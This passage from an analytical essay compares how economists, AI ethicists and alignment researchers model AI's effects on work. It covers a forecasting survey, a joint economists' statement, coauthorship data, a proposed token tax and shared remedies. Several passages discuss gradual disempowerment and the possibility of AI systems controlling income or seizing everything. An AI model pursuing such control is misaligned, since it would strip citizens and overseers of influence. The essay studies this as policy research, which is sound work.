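The real forecasts look much more like the second pair. Karger and colleagues divided the total variation in the economists' answers by source. For labor force participation in 2050, 60% came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, almost 40% from disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.2% from disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress.

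This is good evidence about these economists, but the rapid scenario has no upper bound, so one person may have pictured AI slightly better than people and another AI vastly better. Some apparent disagreement about the economy could therefore be disagreement about how capable the AI is. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written explanations suggested that respondents interpreted the scenario similarly.

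The last figure also depends on how much people expect the scenarios to change participation. In the first invented pair, rapid progress changes it by only four points, so disagreeing about the likelihood of rapid progress has little effect on the forecasts. If both economists believed that rapid progress would reduce participation to 10%, their forecasts would be more than six points apart. Cunningham's explanation may therefore still be right about people who expect AI to transform everything, few of whom seem to have taken part.

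Most of the disagreement was within the groups, not between them. A quarter of the economists put the chance of slow progress at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. The figures for the AI specialists were the same. The four groups' median forecasts for participation in 2050 under rapid progress all fell between 54% and 58%.

The survey's AI specialists were researchers and engineers at AI companies and staff at think tanks. Some of them may work on alignment, but there was no separate group of ethicists or data workers, so the survey's groups don't match the three that worry about AI and work. The survey shows that economists' and AI professionals' forecasts overlap a great deal, but it can't show whether either group shares a theory with people who study content moderators.

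### Similar forecasts, different policies

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies. This is the percentage of each group in favor of five of them:

| | Economists | AI specialists | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining displaced workers | 71.8 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Longer and more generous unemployment insurance | 62.3 | 55.8 | 64.0 |
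| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4 | 34.6 | 47.9 |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 13.7 | 34.6 | 57.1 |

The sixth policy was a large federal program to speed up AI research. None of the six would strengthen unions, spread the ownership of AI companies or set standards for data work, so the survey doesn't measure economists' support for such policies.

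All three groups favored retraining and better unemployment insurance, but they disagreed sharply about guaranteed jobs. The public was about four times as likely as the economists to want them, even though the two groups' forecasts for growth and participation were fairly close.

The economists' predictions do not explain their preferences either. They thought guaranteed jobs would bring more people into the labor force than any other policy in the survey, yet supported them least. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but most supported it anyway. Some saw it as a way to keep society stable. Someone who supported it because it improves workers' outside option, and so their bargaining power, would have given the same answer. Of the four levels of agreement set out at the start, the survey measured predictions and policies fairly well but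 mechanisms hardly at all.

### "We Must Act Now"

*We Must Act Now*, the broadest joint statement on AI and the economy so far, appeared on July 13, 2026. Cunningham organized it with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers have signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for more research, and for policies and institutions to ensure that AI "complements human capabilities and benefits society".

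In the announcement, six people gave different reasons for their support. Daron Acemoglu wants to redirect AI to benefit workers. Brynjolfsson wants AI that complements people instead of imitating them, as he argued in *The Turing Trap*. Both assume that developers can choose what kind of AI to build.

Korinek's reason is the speed of change. He says societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. That would be a reason to prepare even if nobody could influence the technology's direction. Agrawal thinks AI could either raise living standards everywhere or severely concentrate wealth, and that the outcome depends on redesigning political and economic systems. Michael Spence and Cunningham emphasize uncertainty. Cunningham compares the situation to driving in fog, which is a reason to look harder but not yet to turn in any particular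 direction.

Acemoglu and Korinek have published very different estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In a 2024 paper that Karger and colleagues summarize, Acemoglu calculated that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the same year, Korinek described an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income. Over a decade, Acemoglu's figure would make productivity about 0.7% higher than it would otherwise have been, while Korinek's would raise it to more than five times its starting level.

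The two estimates rest on different assumptions about AI, so they do not contradict each other, and either economist may have changed his mind since. But they call for different preparations. If output multiplies and wages collapse, the priority is to share the gains, whereas if AI displaces workers while adding little to output, there are few gains to share and the priority is to build better AI.

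So the statement is what Sunstein would call an incompletely theorized agreement. It is also vague in the way Stix and Maas warned about, since the announcement names no policies. Vagueness is easier to defend in a call for research than in a program for government, because people who don't know what is coming can sensibly agree to find out. But the signatures are evidence of shared alarm, and perhaps of a shared wish for AI to complement people, not of a shared explanation.

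The announcement addresses economists, policymakers and technology leaders. It does not mention unions or the workers who label data and moderate content. "Complementing human capabilities" would not obviously help these workers, because what they do already complements AI. Annotators may earn $2 an hour even though they are indispensable to the model in the way Brynjolfsson recommends.

The appeal also omits the possible loss of citizens' influence, although Agrawal comes close to it when he mentions political systems. All six people quoted are economists. An alignment researcher could agree with the entire appeal and still think it left out the main danger, that the institutions it calls for might stop depending on the people they serve.

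### Who works with whom

Signing a statement takes a few minutes, so it is weak evidence that researchers learn from one another. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) looked for firmer evidence of contact between two of the groups, AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They mapped who had co-written papers between 2020 and 2025, using 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing.

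More than 80% of the collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so those links depended on very few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed a small number of the best-connected authors from the map, the separation between the fields increased sharply.

The 80% is less striking if one field is much larger than the other. If researchers chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within a field when the two fields were equally large. If one field were four times as large as the other, 68% would, because most potential partners would be in the larger field. The dependence on a few authors is therefore the more informative result.

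Writing papers together is also a much stronger connection than reading each other's work. Someone who studies moderators in Nairobi could use an idea from alignment research without ever meeting an alignment researcher, and a map of co-authors would not show it. The Delphi study's discussion of power, for example, cites Kulveit and colleagues alongside *Power and Progress*, a book by the economists Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

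Roytburg and Miller's results are consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of ethics and safety papers, but both studies leave out labor economics. Economists mostly publish in their own journals, so a study of machine learning conference papers would miss nearly all of their work, including anything they have learned from ethics and safety researchers.

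## Whether the causal models match

Writing out each group's causal model and seeing where the predictions conflict tests what researchers believe more directly than coauthorship records do.

| | Economists on displacement | Ethicists on data work | Alignment researchers on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes harm | Machines take over tasks faster than output and new tasks grow | A few large clients buy work through contractors, with secrecy and weak labor law | Firms and states stop depending on people |
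| Who loses leverage, and to whom | Workers, to employers and owners of capital | Data workers, who never had much, to contractors and AI companies | Citizens, to firms, states and perhaps AI systems |
| How capable AI must be | Cheaper than people at some tasks; able to do nearly all of them for a general collapse in wages | No better than today | Better or cheaper than people at most of what firms and states need, including policing and administration |
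| Over what period | Years to decades | Now | Probably decades, and then perhaps permanently |
| What would count against the model | Pay and hiring in heavily automated jobs keep up with the rest | Pay is just as low where workers have direct contracts and enforceable rights | States that no longer need people's work or taxes serve them as well as before |

One person could experience the harms that all three models describe. An annotator in Nairobi might earn $2 an hour today because a distant client sets the terms, lose the job in a few years because AI labels data more cheaply, and grow old in a country whose government no longer needs anyone's work or taxes. The causes differ and act at different times, so evidence for one model is only weak evidence for the others.

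The models also differ in how easy they are to test. Payroll records could provide evidence against the first within a few years, and researchers could test the second now by comparing contractors. The third is harder to test because no state has ever done without its people, so a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying that the government still needed its citizens. A fairer test would be whether governments become less responsive as they get a smaller share of their revenue from wages.

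The columns leave out disagreement within each field. Bivens and Zipperer blame poor wage growth on weak unions and high unemployment rather than on machines, which puts them closer to the ethicists than to the task model. Labor also gets little attention in both AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned up to three risks to each of their 3,550 ethics and safety papers. Biased automated decisions came up in 843 papers, abuse of data workers in 16, and job displacement, unemployment and wage polarization together in 15. Their list of 56 safety risks has no category for labor.

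### Four imaginary futures

The next table applies the models to four cases. An asterisk marks a prediction that follows from a model but that no source states.

| | Economists | Ethicists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a job, but a machine could cheaply replace anyone | Harm: pay falls toward the cost of the machine | Harm: most workers are now as weakly placed as data workers* | Harm: strikes lose their force |
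| AI does all the work, and a universal income makes everyone rich | Mostly no harm* | No harm from data work, which has ended* | Harm: people are rich but have little influence |
| AI stops improving, and outsourced data work continues | Little further harm* | Harm, as before* | Little harm, because firms and states still need people* |
| Few people work, but everyone owns capital | No harm if ownership is fairly equal* | Less harm, if data workers own some too* | Possible harm: owners can be rich without influence |

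The models match most closely in the first case. The bookkeeper whose employer could buy a $30 AI takes a pay cut without losing the job, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect unions to lose leverage merely because AI alternatives exist. But the match depends on the machine being cheap. In Restrepo's model, people could be well paid even though the economy would barely shrink if they stopped working, as long as the computing power needed to replace them were valuable enough in other uses. An alignment researcher would then be as worried as before, even though an economist would see little to worry about.

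In the second case, economists who judge an economy by people's incomes would have few complaints. Brynjolfsson would object, because people without work couldn't stop anyone from later changing the arrangement. The ethicists' judgment would depend on who "everyone" includes. An American program would leave a former annotator in Nairobi with neither a job nor a payment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, accept that full automation would call for a globally administered basic income.

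The third case separates the economists from the ethicists most sharply. Labeling photographs is a new task that people do better than machines, so in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model it raises the demand for labor. The job that the ethicists regard as the harm is part of the recovery in that model. An economist who studies monopsony would notice that the annotator is underpaid, but someone who looked only at employment and the labor share would see an improvement.

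The fourth case, in which everyone owns an equal part of the machines, is a long way from the present. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite figures for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They argue that equal ownership would make incomes nearly equal, because almost all income in a fully automated economy would go to the owners of computers and robots. This equality would last only if people could not sell or accumulate their shares.

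That restriction matters to the alignment researchers' model because someone who can't sell a share can't withdraw money from a company that behaves badly. The rule that keeps ownership equal therefore also removes one way for owners to put pressure on companies. Voting rights could make up for this if companies had to obey the votes. A regular dividend would pay annotators' rent during a strike, but it wouldn't make them harder to replace.

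### From automation to politics

The economists' and alignment researchers' concerns can form a single chain:

automation → lower labor share → weaker bargaining over wages → less tax from wages → less responsive government

| Link | Who studies it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation lowers the labor share | Labor economists | Fairly good for earlier machines, unclear for AI |
| A lower labor share weakens wage bargaining | Labor economists | Poor, because either can change without the other |
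| Weaker wages shrink the tax base | Economists of public finance | Close to arithmetic, if tax rules stay the same |
| A government that needs less tax from citizens responds to them less | Political scientists | Mixed, and best for the survival of oil-rich dictatorships |

The second link is the weakest. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages in a competitive economy peak at a particular labor share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. It estimates that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrialized countries it examines, so technology that lowered the share would raise wages there. The result doesn't apply if the share falls because companies gain market power. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence about bargaining unless we know why it fell.

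A second arrow straight from automation to bargaining power would make the model more accurate, because a cheap substitute weakens workers whatever happens to the labor share. AI can also weaken them without replacing anyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that companies can use software to set pay and monitor performance for each worker individually, which breaks up collective bargaining positions faster than workers can organize. Data workers also enter the causal chain at bargaining, since their position is already poor without any prior automation.

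The third link is firmer. According to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. *Position*, the paper that proposes a token tax, reproduces the two economists' formula for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = L ÷ (1 + εL)

L is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 1, the ceiling is 37.5% of GDP at a labor share of 60%, 28.6% at 40%, and 9.1% at 10%. Governments can tax something else instead, so a falling labor share is more likely to change who pays taxes than to make the state poorer.

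The fourth link depends on who pays taxes. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes, which would keep ordinary people paying. But a household that lived on a government check of $1,000 a month and paid $100 of it back in sales tax would gain no leverage by withholding the $100, because the government could stop the check.

Some economists reach the last step by another route. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) argue that high inequality damages democracy through corruption, populism, public discontent and the influence of the rich, and that a weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality. This could happen even if the state still needed its citizens. In a country where nobody works and everyone receives the same generous income, democracy should be fairly healthy if the danger is inequality, but in trouble if the danger is that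 the state no longer needs its citizens.

If each of the four links had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. But the disempowerment argument doesn't depend on all four. A ruler with automated police could ignore citizens even if their wages and taxes didn't fall.

Each group also assumes things that another group is still studying. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow and then collapse. But Korinek and Suh simulated the collapse as one possibility and did not forecast it.

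Growiec and colleagues, in turn, draw on alignment research. They describe an economy in which AI systems control a growing share of income, and cite Kulveit and colleagues on how companies might hand over that control voluntarily. If AI goes on to seize everything, they write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". The rest of their analysis, including their comparison of policies, assumes that people avoid this outcome, but whether people will stay in charge is the question alignment researchers are asking.

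### Where the models conflict

AI companies need data workers and often treat them badly, which counts against the claim that institutions serve the people they need. Both groups could accept the narrower claim, drawn from the history of forced labor, that people gain power when they can *withhold* something others need.

If people who can't safely refuse to work have little leverage to lose, then the loss that alignment researchers describe would fall mainly on professionals, union members and citizens of democracies. An ethicist could reasonably ask why it becomes a catastrophe when these people lose a protection that annotators in Nairobi never had. The best answer is that even workers with little leverage get something from being needed. An employer who needs annotators has to pay them enough to keep them coming to work, but can pay them nothing once they are no longer needed.

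The other conflict is over redistribution. If inequality is what damages democracy, taxing the owners of AI and paying everyone an income would protect democracy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the payments would give the state leverage over its citizens.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes a scenario in which foreigners begin with 60% of the country's company shares and the government taxes income at 30%. The government becomes the biggest domestic saver and buys many of the new shares that companies issue, so the foreigners' stake gradually passes to the state. An economist might be pleased that the profits now stay in the country, while an alignment researcher would notice that the government has become a major owner of the economy as well as the source of everyone's basic income.

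The economists' own analysis partly supports the worry. Growiec and colleagues point out that if the state taxes capital to pay for a basic income, the capital still belongs to a few people, who have reason to evade the tax and to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. The payments would then depend on a political contest between these owners and people who own nothing.

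But refusing to redistribute would be worse. In one case simulated in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but households with few skills and little wealth consume less than before. The useful disagreement is therefore about the form of redistribution, especially how easily a government could stop it.

### The token tax

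The token tax is a good test because its supporters expect it to address several of these concerns together. AI companies often charge for each token of text, and *Position* proposes adding a percentage tax to that price. The company would owe the tax to the country where the customer is, so Argentina could tax its residents' use of a model that runs on computers in Texas, and the company couldn't avoid the tax by moving the computers. Small AI companies would be exempt, and so would sales to businesses that use AI to make something else.

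An AI company might report fewer tokens than it sold. *Position* would therefore have the cloud company that runs the model check the count in up to three stages:

1. It estimates the number of tokens from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway uses a similar "norm" method against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect the model's inner workings.

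No one can yet do either of the first two reliably, so for now the tax would require the third, which AI companies would resist because it exposes trade secrets. The scheme also misses organizations that run freely available models on their own computers, because no cloud company is involved to do the counting. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips as a starting point.

The paper answers five objections:

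| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The tax would discourage innovation and drive companies abroad | Exempt small companies, and phase the tax in once AI profits are very large |
| Cheap AI spreads its benefits widely, and a tax would slow this down | Wait until AI is transforming the economy |
| The United States and China could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over taxes on digital services | Groups of countries could act together |
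| A tax on computation would be easier to check | If a model became twice as efficient, that tax would halve although the AI did the same work |
| The bureaucracy would be expensive | It would cost less than the revenue that governments stand to lose |

The last reply may be right, but the paper doesn't estimate either cost. The first two replies are also hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to act before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. A legislature could pass the law now with a later effective date, but it would have to trust future legislatures not to repeal it.

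The exemption for businesses is a bigger problem. An employer who replaces a bookkeeper with a $30 AI is buying it to run a business. If the exemption covers that purchase, the AI still costs $30, the bookkeeper's pay still falls to $25, and the employer has as much reason to automate as before. *Position* is inconsistent here, because it also says that robot taxes should remove the incentive to choose AI over people and that regulators should find out which companies use AI labor. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, but it removes most of the tax's power to protect jobs.

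Others would make employers pay. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo wants a 10% surcharge set aside for displaced workers, according to The AI Daily Brief. He compares it to the payroll taxes employers already pay, which suggests he means it to cover business use.

Economists disagree about the token tax even as a source of money. Korinek and Lockwood accept it for final users but oppose taxing computing hardware for now, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Growiec and colleagues find the token tax the least effective against inequality of the policies they compare. It might help at first, but they expect AI software to become so abundant that nearly all the income goes to owners of the hardware it runs on. If people buy $100 billion worth of tokens a year, a 10% tax raises $10 billion. If they later buy 20 times as many tokens at a hundredth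 of the price, the tax raises only $2 billion. The two papers' recommendations are less opposed than they look, because Korinek and Lockwood focus mostly on the near future and think governments may later need to tax what AI systems accumulate.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that improving taxes on capital income in general would probably do more than any tax on AI alone. Michel objects in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that even a 100% tax wouldn't raise enough to close the US budget deficit, and that AI development would move abroad. This is a reason to doubt that a token tax could pay for a generous basic income, though taxing customers where they live would weaken the incentive to move.

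The ethicists' model gives little reason to support or oppose the tax. *Position* predicts that the tax would help poorer countries, because they could tax AI that their residents use. Kenya would collect revenue from Kenyan customers but nothing for the labels that Kenyans produce, and the annotators' contracts would stay the same.

Alignment researchers could argue for or against the tax. It would give the state money that didn't come from people's work, but Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue progressively, partly to subsidize human participation in important sectors. Spending the money on human judges and officials, rather than on monthly checks, would keep some people in positions where they could refuse an order.

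### Which remedies all three models support

| | Economists | Ethicists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that complements workers | Support | Little help by itself* | Support while it keeps people necessary |
| Retraining | Support while people have tasks to move to | Little help | Little help once AI can do the new jobs too* |
| Collective bargaining | Mostly support, with doubts about its reach | Strong support | Support while people can still withhold something* |
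| Supply-chain labor standards | Support where employers hold pay down* | Strong support | No objection, but little effect on citizens' influence* |
| Universal income | Divided | Help if it reaches data workers* | Divided: it meets needs but deepens dependence |
| Shared capital ownership | Broad support | Help if data workers get a share* | Safer than payments, but still relies on the state |
| Token tax | Divided | Little effect* | Divided* |

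Asterisks again mark inferences.

Bell and Korinek, Brynjolfsson, and Drago and Laine all want AI that complements workers, but this doesn't satisfy the ethicists, because annotators already complement AI and still earn little. Retraining doesn't satisfy them either, given Kinyua's complaint that talk of reskilling leaves data labelers out.

Economists disagree about several of the remedies because they are trying to fix different problems. *The AI Layoff Trap* examines which remedies would stop companies from automating more than is good even for their owners. In an example using the paper's illustrative proportions, an industry has seven companies whose workers each earn $100 a day. An AI does one worker's job for $30, so the employer saves $70. The worker gets $30 from other jobs or benefits and is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the seven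 companies together lose $35 in sales, or $5 each. The employer compares its $70 saving with its own $5 loss and ignores the $30 that its rivals lose.

A tax of $30 on each automated job would make the employer take the whole loss into account. A universal income wouldn't, because everyone receives it whether or not a machine replaces them, so the $70, $5 and $30 stay the same. Retraining helps if it leads to a better-paid job, and sales recover fully if the worker gets back to $100 a day. Giving workers part of the profits helps a little. Bargaining can make layoffs more expensive, but a company's own workers can't negotiate over sales that its rivals lose.

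These results depend on owners spending little of their extra profit in the same industry. They also concern only excessive automation, so they don't show that a basic income fails to prevent poverty or that unions fail to raise pay. A higher tax on automation isn't always better, either. In the same simulated case where poorer households lose from automation, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* finds that a tax high enough to eliminate automation would lower total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by 39%.

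Supply-chain standards are the clearest example of a remedy that matters a lot to one group and very little to another. If an annotator produces work worth $10 an hour and earns $2, a minimum of $4 would double the annotator's pay and still leave the client $6. An economist who studies monopsony could support that minimum, provided it applied in whichever country the client hired. The minimum would not help a bookkeeper in Ohio, or a citizen whose government no longer responded to the public.

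Shared ownership has wider appeal, but the three groups would want different versions. Korinek and Lockwood favor public funds that invest in AI companies, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* includes a proposal for AI companies to pay their taxes in stock. Either would spread the gains if the government spent the returns on everyone. To alignment researchers, it matters a great deal whether the government or citizens hold the shares, because a government that owns them gains leverage that its citizens don't. Data workers would benefit only if ownership extended across borders, and national funds aren't designed for that.

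Of the remedies, collective bargaining comes closest to having the support of all three groups. Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, especially in the white-collar jobs that AI is likely to disrupt. Data workers have formed their own unions and associations. Kulveit and colleagues include tools for collective bargaining, in a broad sense, among the ways to strengthen human influence. The groups' reasons are also more alike here than for the other remedies, since each wants people to be able to act together to refuse things that would be too risky to refuse alone.

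The groups would still use that power for different ends. A union of bookkeepers might seek a veto over automation, while annotators might want a contract that binds the client, and public employees might want the right to question an AI's decisions. The bookkeepers' and public employees' demands become harder to win as machines become able to replace strikers. Annotators already face this problem because other people can replace them.
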